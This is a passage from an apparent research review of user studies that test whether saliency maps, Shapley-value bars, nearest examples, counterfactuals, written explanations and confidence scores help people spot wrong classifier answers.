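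The students' choice has some merit if somebody might tamper with the images, because the adversarially trained networks are far safer. Under attack, they got 68% of the clothing images right, compared with 10% for the ordinary network, but the students weren't judging resistance to attack either. Their maps also weren't clearly more faithful. Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels a map marks as most important and checking how much the network's output worsened. For the clothing images, the three networks scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23, while average trust differed by more than a point.

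The study didn't record whether the students would have followed the answers, or whether they trusted right answers more than wrong ones. A designer who chose a network by these ratings would have picked one of the two networks with more errors.

### Predicting what a network will do

Asking people to predict the network's answers is a harder test of understanding. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a trained VGG-16 would detect a particular animal in each of 14 photographs. The animal was a cat in half the cases and a horse in the other half. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's results, including three objects it had missed and three false detections. Half the participants saw saliency maps of those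 12 examples. Half also saw the network's scores.

Participants who saw saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). Scores had no significant effect, and neither maps nor scores changed how confident people were in their predictions.

The network was wrong on eight of the 14 photographs, so predicting a mistake every time would have been right 57% of the time. Participants expected the network to be correct 67% of the time. Across all the groups, they predicted 79% of its correct detections but only 47% of its false detections and 37% of its misses. They were therefore worst at foreseeing mistakes, which is what a user most needs to do when deciding whether to overrule a classifier. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution, however, that they didn't design the experiment to compare these types of case.

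The maps did change what people noticed. When asked which features the network used, participants with maps named things a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or outlines, 84% of the time, compared with 55% for those without maps, who more often mentioned the background or colour. This may have drawbacks as well as benefits. Poor lighting or low contrast can cause an error, but it affects the whole photograph, so there is no particular place for a map to mark. The snow behind the wolves was easier to show because it was in a specific part of the image. When the network missed an animal, the map was often nearly blank, which gave people little idea of what had been missing.

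### Heat maps against similar examples

Another kind of explanation shows the few training images most similar to the new one, as measured by the network's internal features. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared such examples with heat maps in a task similar to the doctor's. The 320 lay participants saw a photograph, along with the top label and confidence score from a trained network, ResNet-34, and decided whether the label was right.

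One group got no explanation. The second got a Grad-CAM map, and the third got a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's confidence. The fourth got a map from software unrelated to ResNet-34 that highlights the most noticeable object in any photograph. The fifth saw the three nearest training images from the predicted category. Half the participants judged everyday ImageNet photographs, and the other half judged dog breeds.

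| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, nearest examples did significantly better than both Grad-CAM and a map that ignored the classifier, and Grad-CAM did no better than that map. Similarly, in Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, even highlighting random words made people agree with the classifier more often. On dog images the order reversed, and people who saw nearest examples or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than those who saw only the score.

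About two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because the researchers had altered the photographs to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group judging dogs. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations generally made people accept more labels, except for the map of the most noticeable object. Accepting more labels tends to lower accuracy when most of them are wrong.

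The network is mostly right in ordinary use, so they also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs in their natural proportions. Explanations did better in this estimate. On ImageNet, people with only the score would get 84.8% right and people with heat maps up to 88.8%, while a simple rule that accepts any label above a fixed confidence would get 80.8%. On dogs, the same kind of rule would get 81.1%. People with only the score or with heat maps would do worse than the rule, but people with nearest examples would get 82.9%.

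People may have made some of these gains just by agreeing more often with a network that is usually right. That can't explain the benefit of examples on ImageNet, because they added about 4 points on both the unaltered photographs and the altered ones, where every label was wrong and agreeing more often could only lower people's scores. Examples seem to have helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, at least for everyday objects.

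The experiment may understate the value of examples. Before each question, everyone saw a definition of the predicted category and three random training images from it. The group given nothing more had still seen examples of the category, so the comparison measures only the added benefit of examples closer to the image in question. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers, who averaged 76.7% with examples and 68.0% with Grad-CAM. They call this difference significant, but with six people in one group and five in the other, it could easily be due to chance.

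In HIVE, Kim and colleagues' 2022 evaluation of visual explanations, explanations led people to believe wrong predictions, which is consistent with the results for altered dogs.

### Why examples can help, and when they don't

An explanation helps a user judge an answer only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong. For confidence scores, the equivalent property is called discrimination. Heat maps often look the same for right and wrong answers. In one of the altered photographs, ResNet-34 labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the heat map marked the bird, as it would have for a correct label. The three nearest lorikeet images showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so a person with no knowledge of birds could see that something was wrong.

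Examples also helped people accept correct labels. When an animal was partly hidden and the network's confidence was low, close-ups of the same species let people confirm a label that people using heat maps rejected.

Developers have usually tested heat maps by checking whether the hottest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, which is quick and needs no participants. But a map can cover the object perfectly without helping the user identify it. Nguyen and colleagues found that such scores correlated only weakly with whether people judged the label correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and for dogs it was close to zero.

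Comparing images helps only if the user can see the difference between them, which explains the difficulty with dog images. If the network confuses a mountain dog with a Gordon setter, the nearest examples are dogs that look almost the same, and someone who doesn't know the breeds will take the resemblance as confirmation. The examples are also a biased sample, because they all come from the category the network chose. A doctor who sees three melanomas that resemble a patient's mole doesn't see the three harmless moles that might resemble it just as well. Also showing the nearest cases from the second most likely category would make the comparison fairer, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this.

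The mushroom experiments at Linz, which used a different set of pictures, support examples over heat maps. The app in the first two experiments showed both nearest examples and Grad-CAM heat maps, so the team couldn't tell which had improved people's decisions. Visitors at the festival said they had struggled with Grad-CAM and looked mostly at the examples. JKU VDS Lab then ran a third experiment with 501 people, in which each group given explanations saw only one kind. Nearest examples improved decisions most overall.

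The team had noticed that some explanations looked reassuring and others suspicious, such as a heat map that highlighted the forest floor instead of the mushroom, and deliberately included both kinds. Nearest examples seemed particularly effective when a reassuring explanation came with a right answer or a suspicious one with a wrong answer. But the researchers picked the mushrooms by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how often explanations in a real app would match the answers in this way.

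Image-to-image correspondences are meant to combine a heat map's guidance on where to look with an example the user can compare. The software shows a similar image and links matching parts, so that a box on the photographed dog's muzzle connects to a box on the muzzle in the example. These links could help users tell the mountain dog from the setter if they direct attention to a marking that differs. They could also mislead, because the links come from the network, and a network that has confused two breeds may link the parts they have in common.

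The Linz team tested a related kind of explanation, a heat map tied to named concepts about mushrooms. Like nearest examples, it seemed to work best when it looked reassuring for a right answer or suspicious for a wrong one. This result is encouraging for explanations that users can check part by part, but it is only indirect evidence about correspondences, because the heat map was tied to named concepts and not to a second image.

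All the networks that people judged in these experiments were convolutional. Bhusal and colleagues list transformers and vision-language models as a next step for their own method, and maps for those models need the same test with users. Even if a mole classifier built on one of them had sharper maps than Grad-CAM's 14 × 14 grid, its supplier would still have to show that doctors reject more of its wrong answers when they see the maps.

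## Feature attributions and written explanations in decision support

A bank's classifier works from a list of facts, such as income, age and existing debts, rather than an image. For such models, designers often show a feature attribution, which gives each fact a share of the prediction, or a few sentences of reasons. Both look more precise than a heat map, but in most experiments neither has made users better at spotting wrong answers.

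### How Shapley values divide a prediction

Many feature attributions use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a payment among people who earned it together. In a classifier, the same method divides the prediction among the features. The software adds the features one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction. A feature's effect can depend on which others the software has already added, so the software averages that effect over every possible order.

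With F for the set of all features and v(S) for the prediction when the model knows only the features in S, the share of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In a made-up example, a classifier uses marital status and occupation to estimate the chance that someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For a married executive, the estimate is 25% using neither fact, 45% using only marital status, 40% using only occupation, and 80% using both. Adding marital status first raises the estimate by 20 points, from 25% to 45%. Adding it second raises the estimate by 40 points, from 40% to 80%. Its share of the increase is the average, 30 points. Occupation adds 15 points when it comes first and 35 when it comes second, so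 its share is 25 points. The two shares sum to 55 points, the full difference between 25% and 80%.

Most classifiers need a value for every feature, so to leave one out, the software usually substitutes values from other people's records and averages the resulting predictions. The number of orders in which features can be added rises from two with two features to 40,320 with eight, so the software often has to estimate each feature's share of the prediction.

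A screen can show the shares as bars, with one colour for features that raise the chance and another for those that lower it. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 display also had a bar for the starting point, because a person with average attributes probably earns less than $50,000. In the example, the starting point of 25% is 25 points below even odds. The next table adds a married salesperson, whose chance the classifier puts at 30% from occupation alone and 52% from occupation and marriage together.

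| Bar | Married executive | Married salesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −25 | −25 |
| Marital status | +30 | +21 |
| Occupation | +25 | +6 |
| Total (distance from 50%) | +30 | +2 |
| Predicted chance of more than $50,000 | 80% | 52% |

For the salesperson, the positive and negative bars almost cancel out, as designers hoped they would for an uncertain prediction. A user could see from this that the classifier is nearly undecided, but only by adding up the bars, and the real display had nine of them. Someone who looks only for the main reason will find a long bar for marital status in both cases, and will probably think it a sensible reason both times.

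### Shapley bars in the income experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this hope in a second experiment with only nine new participants, who predicted incomes with the same trained model as before but saw Shapley bars instead of confidence scores. The researchers compared them with 18 people from the first experiment, nine who had seen only the model's answer and nine who had also seen its confidence score.

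People shown Shapley bars switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Their overall switch rate did not differ detectably from that of people shown no explanation (p = .66). People shown confidence scores switched more often than either group, mainly when the score was high. Final accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, although the bars seemed, if anything, to lower it.

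An experiment with groups this small could easily miss a real effect, and the researchers recruited the bars group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Their pairwise p-values also look too small. They report p < .001 for the difference between scores and bars, but the overall test of the three groups gave p = .028. Given that result and only 27 people, a standard comparison of any two groups could not give a value much below .02. The experiment is reasonable evidence that bars are a poorer guide to confidence than a score, but not that bars have no effect.

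In two low-confidence cases that Zhang and colleagues show, marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income, as it often was in confident cases. They suspect that people without training in machine learning judged whether the top features made sense and didn't think to add up the attribution bars. Some participants may have ignored the bars or found them overwhelming, and the attribution method may not have reflected the model's confidence faithfully.

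*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) also found little benefit from explanations. It compared people given no AI help, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. Predictions tended to make people more accurate. People could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent, but explanations did not significantly change this ability.

### Explanations of right and wrong advice

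In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test, with about 100 online workers for each version of the display. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The advice came from language models that were about as accurate as people. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, compared with 85% to 87% for people in pilot studies, and on 65% of the law questions, compared with 67% for people. Participants saw the advice from the start and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

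Every participant who had AI help saw a confidence score. For the reviews, some also saw the words that LIME estimated had most influenced the AI. For the law questions, no software produced good enough explanations, so one of the researchers wrote them.

None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone did. On beer reviews, for example, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and people who also saw the influential words were right 88% of the time (p = .24). Both groups did better than the AI alone (84%) or people alone (82%), so the task left room for people and the AI to correct each other's mistakes.

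On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer had opposite effects that don't show in the averages. It made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations led people to accept advice whether or not it was correct. On book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got the reviews that the AI misjudged right, so its mistakes may have been obvious enough to make participants wary.

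The explanations for the law questions made the AI's mistakes hard to spot. The explanations of right answers came from a test-preparation book. For each wrong answer, the researcher wrote a logical supporting argument in the same tone and at the same length, so that it would sound as good as the explanation of a right answer. This is a fair imitation of a fluent language model, but the results apply less to explanations that get worse when the answer is wrong.

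Bansal and colleagues also tried to make people more cautious when the AI was unsure. When its confidence was below a threshold, their "adaptive" display explained the second most likely answer as well as the first. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. For the reviews, the threshold was the median confidence, about 89%, and seven of the AI's eight mistakes fell below it, along with 18 correct answers. Being more sceptical of all 25 would not help much unless people could also tell which seven were wrong.

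On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the adaptive display with highlighted phrases chosen by a researcher rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The group that saw the highlights was not significantly more accurate.

### Knowledge of the task

The same type of explanation can work for one task and fail for another. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) had 782 people predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people predict whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said that, of the two subjects, they knew more about reoffending. For each of 32 cases, participants answered alone, saw a machine-learning model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The model's confidence was high for some cases and low for others.

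Wang and Yin gave one group no explanation. The other groups saw how important each feature was to the model, how much each feature contributed to the particular prediction, the most similar past cases, or a counterfactual. They judged whether the explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it appropriately.

On the forest task, many of the explanations met none of these criteria. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that on the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of them than the other explanations did. Someone with views about crime can at least question whether a defendant's age should count for so much, while few people know how much an area's elevation should count towards a prediction of spruce. But the two tasks differ in other ways, and people who feel knowledgeable about reoffending are not necessarily good at predicting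 it.

### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations show what would have changed an answer, for example that a loan applicant earning $40,000 would have been approved with an income of $45,000. Many researchers expected these explanations to suit people best, because everyday explanations also tend to say why one thing happened rather than another. But in Wang and Yin's experiment, counterfactuals did not seem to make trust more appropriate, even on the task people knew more about.

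In principle, a counterfactual can indicate low confidence. If a small change would reverse the answer, the case lies close to the classifier's decision boundary. But users have to judge what counts as small, and it isn't obvious whether $5,000 of income is a bigger change than three years of age. As with Shapley bars, users have to infer the classifier's confidence from the explanation.

Counterfactual explanations may help people recognise a bad model more than they help people spot a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Dodge and colleagues in which people judged whether a model was fair. Explanations that highlighted only the features that could flip a prediction alarmed people more than full lists of each feature's contribution, and so helped them recognise the unfair model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of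 xAI* (2022) also reports benefits from counterfactuals and shortcomings of confidence scores. However, it assessed both as ways of explaining an AI agent's behaviour, which is not what confidence scores are for.

A newer type of counterfactual explanation gives ranges instead of single values. A point counterfactual might state that a house would be worth over $300,000 with 120 square metres of floor space, while an interval counterfactual might give a range of 115 to 140 square metres. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared both types with feature importance scores and with no explanation. The 236 participants estimated house prices with help from a model that was not a classifier, since it predicted a number.

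People with interval counterfactuals made better estimates than people with no explanation, and they more often chose to let the AI predict the price instead of doing it themselves. People with point counterfactuals or importance scores did not differ significantly from the group without explanations on either measure. Röber and colleagues call intervals clearly superior, but they also report no significant differences between the kinds of explanation, which leaves open whether intervals work better than points.

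The extra reliance also appeared only when participants could see all ten features of the house. When the researchers hid three of them, every group delegated more than half of the decisions to the AI, and explanations made no detectable difference. People who know they lack information may already have enough reason to delegate. An interval may also be less useful to someone who can't see whether the house falls inside it.

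Participants tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI, so relying on it more could improve their results even if their judgement didn't improve. To show appropriate reliance, they would have to delegate more on the houses where the AI was better than they were, and the reported comparisons don't test this. Participants who had seen intervals were no better than the others at predicting the AI's estimates, so they had probably not learned much about how it worked.

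### Why people accept explained mistakes

People may trust a system that explains itself because they take its ability to give reasons as a sign of competence, without looking closely at the reasons. Psychologists had found that people comply more often with a request that comes with a justification, even an empty one. Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested whether this also applies to software, using a prototype that recommended meals. Each of their 30 participants saw real explanations, explanations with no information, or none. Those who saw empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who saw real ones.

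Groups of about ten people are too small to show that the two kinds of explanation are equivalent, and the similarity was in what people said rather than what they did. Lai and Tan's result is stronger evidence because people followed the classifier's answers more often when random words were highlighted.

A second account is that people skip explanations because checking them takes effort. This can be a sensible choice when checking earns little extra money, as in Bansal's experiment. Participants earned 5 cents for each review they answered correctly, and the AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews. If someone who always followed the AI had instead studied every explanation, and had caught half of the AI's mistakes without rejecting any right answers, they would have earned an average of 0.16 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.4 cents more per review, not counting the bonuses for high totals.

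Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested the effort account directly by asking participants to find the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. A path drawn through a maze is easy to check because any wall in the way is visible. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the advice easy compared with solving the maze unaided. Raising the reward for a right answer also affected how often people followed wrong advice. Neither result would make sense if people responded only to the presence of an explanation.

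Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had people make decisions about food with a simulated AI, and compared ordinary explanations with "cognitive forcing" displays that held back the AI's suggestion, for example until users had made their own decision. These displays reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. The benefit may depend on the task, since answering first made no clear difference in the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues.

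In a third account, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people do better than the AI only if it lets them verify the answer, and that explanations rarely do this. The path through the maze is an exception. Shapley bars don't let people verify the answer because they only show what the model used, and a model can use sensible features and still be wrong about a particular person. For example, participants could not have learned what a person earned in 1994 by studying the bar for marital status for longer.

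These accounts overlap, since an answer that nobody can verify would take endless effort to check, but they lead to different predictions about rewards. If effort is the main obstacle, people should check explanations more when they can earn more by doing so. On the law questions, a right answer earned 30 cents and the AI was wrong 35% of the time, so catching half of its mistakes was worth 0.35 × 0.5 × 30 = 5.25 cents per question, about 13 times as much as on the reviews. Yet among the participants who mentioned using the explanations, only 2% on the law questions said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, compared with 17% on the reviews.

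Bansal and colleagues suggest that checking took more effort on the law questions because they were harder. This keeps the effort account plausible but makes it more like Fok and Weld's, because checking an argument about logic largely means solving the problem again. The percentages come from short comments by a sample of participants, and only 17 people in total mentioned checking. More people (29) said they used the highlighted words to read faster, which saved effort but may have led them to skip the sentence that contradicted the AI. In one of the reviews that Bansal and colleagues show, a reader could easily miss the negative ending after a highlighted positive opening.

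Wang and Yin's results fit the verification account best, because the same kinds of explanation were more useful on the task people knew more about, where they had some basis for judging the explanations. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), in which participants thought aloud while they made decisions, is also consistent with this account. Feature-based explanations led participants to rely too much on wrong predictions, whereas examples, which give users something to compare with the case, reduced overreliance and helped people do better than either they or the AI could alone. That analysis was exploratory, however, and the experiment with dog breeds showed that examples can also mislead.

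The competence account explains why empty or random explanations have any effect, but not why a drawn path reduces overreliance. It also predicts that Shapley bars would make people switch more often, which did not happen in Zhang's small experiment. Researchers could test the other two accounts directly by paying people well to study explanations that can't reveal a mistake, such as Shapley bars for a stranger's income. If the higher pay didn't reduce the number of wrong answers people followed, lack of effort would not be the main problem.

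### Written explanations from language models

Chat models can write a paragraph of reasons for any answer, so they can easily produce a convincing explanation that nobody can check. In a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, people judged how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. Readers can see an explanation's length at a glance and take it as a sign of competence. Long explanations resemble the empty ones in the meal recommender, but they do contain some information, though not enough to show whether the answer is right.

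Written explanations are especially risky when the user can't see what the model saw. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem for vision-language models, which blind people use to learn what is in a photograph. The models usually answered first and wrote an explanation afterwards. Unlike a Shapley value, such an explanation is not calculated from the prediction, and it might not describe how the model reached its answer.

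In one example, a model had to identify the time of day in a photograph. It answered "noon", and its explanation cited a clock on a building and shadows from a sun at its highest point. The correct answer was "afternoon". The shadows did not show the sun at its highest point, and the explanation left out the time on the clock.

He and colleagues designed two scores to catch these faults. For visual fidelity, a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, and a model that can see the image answers them. The score is the share of "yes" answers, which was 0.50 for the noon explanation. For contrastiveness, the software hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation, then estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each one. With a₀ for the model's answer, the score is

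$$\frac{P(\text{explanation supports } a_0)}{\sum_{j} P(\text{explanation supports } a_j)}.$$

The noon explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98 and "afternoon" with 0.72. The other options had almost no support, so the explanation's contrastiveness was about 0.98 / 1.72 = 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, which is low enough to clearly warn users about the explanation even though it sounds fine.

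The researchers then showed people questions, answers and explanations without the images, and asked whether each answer was right. Thirty participants saw each version of the display. On questions that required common sense and outside knowledge, adding the combined score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over the explanation alone. The score also reduced how often people believed wrong answers by 15.4 points and how often they doubted right ones by 5.3. Random scores did not produce the same gain, so the presence of a number alone does not explain it. The analysis excluded "unsure" responses, which could distort the comparison if the scores changed how often people felt sure.

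People seem to have treated the combined score as an ordinary confidence score, since the results hardly changed when He and colleagues gave the same numbers a different label, such as "AI confidence". Better-calibrated scores were also associated with better decisions, though the researchers compared only a few kinds of score. A list of the details that the checking model had and had not confirmed worked at least as well as the visual fidelity score, but replacing the contrastiveness score with a description made people less accurate.

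This fits Fok and Weld's account, except that another model verified the explanations because the participants couldn't. By default that model was GPT-4o, which was more capable than two of the three models whose explanations it checked, so some of the benefit may have come from getting a better second opinion.

A doctor with the patient in the room can check some explanations without another model. If the mole classifier's explanation mentions a ragged left border, the doctor can look at the border. A phrase such as "features typical of melanoma" is too vague to check. Even if the border is ragged, that may not support the diagnosis, because many harmless moles have ragged borders too. The doctor also needs to know what distinguishes this mole from the harmless ones.

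## Showing confidence and an explanation together

A mole classifier's output of "melanoma, 55%" gives the doctor a reason to be careful. Many systems also show a heat map or a list of reasons beside the score. The explanation matters most when the classifier is both unsure and wrong, because the low score alone should make the doctor look again, and the explanation can strengthen or undo that effect.

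### How an explanation could change the effect of a score

An explanation could add information to the confidence score, repeat the same information, or outweigh the score in users' decisions. The table uses invented figures to show how each case would affect the share of low-confidence answers that users follow.

| | Followed when the answer is right | Followed when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 50% | 40% |
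| Explanation adds information | 60% | 25% |
| Explanation repeats the score | 50% | 40% |
| Explanation outweighs the score | 70% | 60% |

A heat map adds information to a confidence score if it tends to look worse for wrong answers than for right ones with the same score. For example, it might highlight a pen line on the skin instead of the mole. Shapley bars that almost cancel out only give the same information as a score near 50%. An explanation outweighs the score if users find it persuasive and ignore the number, so that they follow uncertain answers almost as often as confident ones.

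Both columns are necessary, because an explanation that lowered both shares equally would only have made users more cautious.

### Salary predictions

In 2023, Papantonis and Belle asked 112 online workers to do the census task that Zhang and colleagues had used, with the income threshold raised to $100,000 to allow for inflation. On each trial, participants answered before seeing a trained classifier's prediction, then gave a final answer and rated how much they had relied on the prediction and how much they trusted it. The classifier was right on 75% of the trials. Its confidence was at most 65% on half of them and at least 80% on the rest.

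One group saw only the prediction, and a second also saw the confidence score. A third saw the score and the classifier's recall for each category, which is the share of actual high or low earners that it correctly identifies. The fourth saw all of this plus Shapley-based charts of what drove that prediction and the model's predictions overall.

| Shown with the prediction | Rise in self-rated reliance when confidence was high | Rise in trust when confidence was high |
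|---|---|---|
| Score | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| Score and recall | None detectable | None detectable |
| Score, recall and explanations | None detectable | 8.4% |

The first and last rows suggest that explanations affected users more than the score did, at least in their reliance. But the recall figures may be responsible, because reliance was already flat in the group that saw recall without explanations.

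Recall is easy to misread. Papantonis and Belle describe the classifier's 91% recall for low earners as its success rate when it predicts a low income, but recall is the share of actual low earners that the classifier identifies. A classifier that finds 50 of 100 high earners and wrongly labels five other people as high earners has a recall of 50%, yet 50 of its 55 high-income predictions are right. When participants were unsure and the classifier was confident of a high income, those who saw its poor recall for high earners switched to its answer in 41% of disagreements, compared with 57% for those who saw only the confidence score. The participants who saw the recall may have been discounting predictions that were likely to be right.

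Adding explanations to the score didn't make people more accurate. When participants and the classifier were both confident, people's accuracy fell slightly after they saw the advice, but the fall was significant only in the group with explanations. That group understood the model better. In a quiz afterwards, 64% of them could name the most influential feature for a particular person, and nobody in the other groups could. They were no better at judging whether a prediction was correct, although the quiz had only two questions on this.

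The main comparisons group trials by confidence, not by whether the classifier was right, so they don't show what explanations did to low-confidence errors.

### The user's own confidence

Papantonis and Belle also recorded how sure participants were before they saw the advice, and this mattered more than the classifier's confidence. Self-rated reliance was 7.8% lower when participants were sure of their own answer, but only 2.4% higher when the classifier was confident. Trust, however, was 5% higher when participants were sure. A likely reason is that people who are sure often find that the classifier agrees with them, so it seems trustworthy even though they don't need it.

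Differences in self-confidence between groups can therefore distort comparisons of their switch rates. The switch rate was 50% in the group that saw only the prediction and 34% in the group with explanations. Suppose that people in both groups switch in 60% of disagreements when unsure and 20% when sure. If one group is unsure in 75% of its disagreements and the other in 35%, their switch rates will be 50% and 34% even though the display has no effect. Random assignment should keep such differences in self-confidence small, but with about 28 people per group it can't rule them out. The group with explanations did start with higher unaided accuracy than the group that saw only predictions.

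Agreement rates have a similar problem, because people can agree with a classifier without relying on it. In 29% of the trials where participants agreed with the classifier, they rated their reliance on it below 3 out of 7, so they had mostly followed their own judgement.

Papantonis and Belle warn that combined results can mislead, and give an example of what they call Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups. In the group that saw only scores, advice significantly improved accuracy overall, but the improvement was not significant for confident or unconfident predictions taken separately. Each participant saw equal numbers of both, so the overall gain is the average of the two gains and can't be absent from both. Only the statistical significance disappeared, which often happens when researchers halve their data, so this isn't really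 Simpson's paradox. The warning is still sound, because advice helped mainly when the participant was unsure and the classifier was confident, and an analysis that ignored participants' self-confidence would have missed this.

### Can users see uncertainty in an explanation?

An explanation can repeat the information in a confidence score only if users can tell from the explanation how sure the classifier is. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues tested this in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), with two experiments that varied the classifier's uncertainty without displaying it. In one experiment, 659 people each identified a single handwritten digit. In the other, 665 people each judged whether a single online review was good, average or bad. The advice came from trained neural networks. The researchers measured uncertainty by running each network many times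 with random parts switched off and calculating how much the results varied.

Some participants saw only the network's answer. Others also saw an explanation in one of these styles, which the researchers named after kinds of logical reasoning:

- Inductive explanations showed the three most similar training examples.
- Abductive explanations were a heat map over the digit or highlighted words in the review.
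- Deductive explanations were written reasons for the digit, or a chart of how strongly particular words counted for each sentiment.

People who saw explanations could barely tell when the network was unsure. They described it as "very confident" on 84% of digits when its uncertainty was low and 78% when it was high. For reviews, the figures were 86% and 78%.

The explanations did change how often people agreed with the network. The next table gives the odds of agreement relative to showing no explanation, so 1 means no effect. The figures come from the published regression coefficients, and a dash means no significant difference.

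| Explanation | Digits, network sure | Digits, network unsure | Reviews, network sure | Reviews, network unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | 3.8 | 3.7 | – | 2.8 |
| Heat map or highlighted words | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| Written reasons or word weights | – | – | – | 2.7 |

Heat maps and highlighted words made people agree with the network less when it was sure and more when it was unsure, the reverse of what a confidence score should do. On reviews without explanations, the odds of agreement were about nine times higher when the network was sure, even though nobody saw a score, presumably because participants found the same reviews difficult as the network did. With highlighted words, that difference disappeared. The highlighted words seem to have outweighed people's own reading of the review, rather than a displayed score.

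Similar examples were the most persuasive explanations for digits when the network's confidence was high. When a high-confidence prediction was wrong, showing similar examples reduced the odds of a correct final answer by 88% compared with showing no explanation.

These effects may depend heavily on the chosen cases. Cau and colleagues used different digits for each style, with only four for each combination of style and network uncertainty, so one misleading heat map could strongly affect the results. They also chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each level of uncertainty, so following the uncertain answers less often would not have improved people's decisions.

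### People who enjoy effortful thinking

The same explanation may also affect people differently. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from two of their own experiments, in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 judged job applicants. Everyone had help from a trained classifier and saw its confidence and an explanation. Some saw a local explanation (a feature attribution), and others saw a "model-centric" one, such as a rule or a summary of how the model behaves. Because everyone saw an explanation, the analysis can compare the two kinds but can't show what either adds to a confidence score.

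When the classifier was right, local explanations helped users at both levels of confidence. Across 1,066 decisions, the coefficients imply that the explanations raised users' accuracy from 49% to 59% when confidence was low and from 73% to 81% when it was high.

When the classifier was wrong and unsure, the effect of local explanations depended on users' need for cognition, a personality trait that psychologists measure by asking people how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The explanations reduced overreliance among people who scored low on this trait and increased it among people who scored high.

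| Share of wrong, low-confidence answers followed | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition, as stated in the text | 28% | 11% |
| High need for cognition, as stated in the text | 17% | 24% |
| Low need for cognition, from the coefficients | 81% | 62% |
| High need for cognition, from the coefficients | 67% | 80% |

Both sets of percentages show an effect in the same direction, but they give different rates of overreliance. Cau and Spano don't explain the difference. The published coefficients use the hiring task as their baseline, so the percentages in the text may be for the loan task or an average.

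The evidence for the reversal is weak and comes from only 133 decisions. The odds ratio comparing local with model-centric explanations was 5.16 times as large among people high in need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thinking) as among people low in it (p = .041), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 25. Neither the reduction in the low group (p = .10) nor the increase in the high group (p of roughly .2, as implied by the coefficients) is significant on its own.

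Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking study the explanation more closely and persuade themselves to accept the answer. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also suggest withholding or rewording local explanations for these users when the classifier is unsure, which would be premature on this evidence.

### Explanations that cite evidence

*AI, Take the Wheel* studied explanations in a trivia tournament, where players had more reason to check them than paid survey workers usually do. The 23 experienced players competed in teams. For some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers, confidence scores and written explanations, and then gave a final answer. The systems used language models, so their scores were not the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier.

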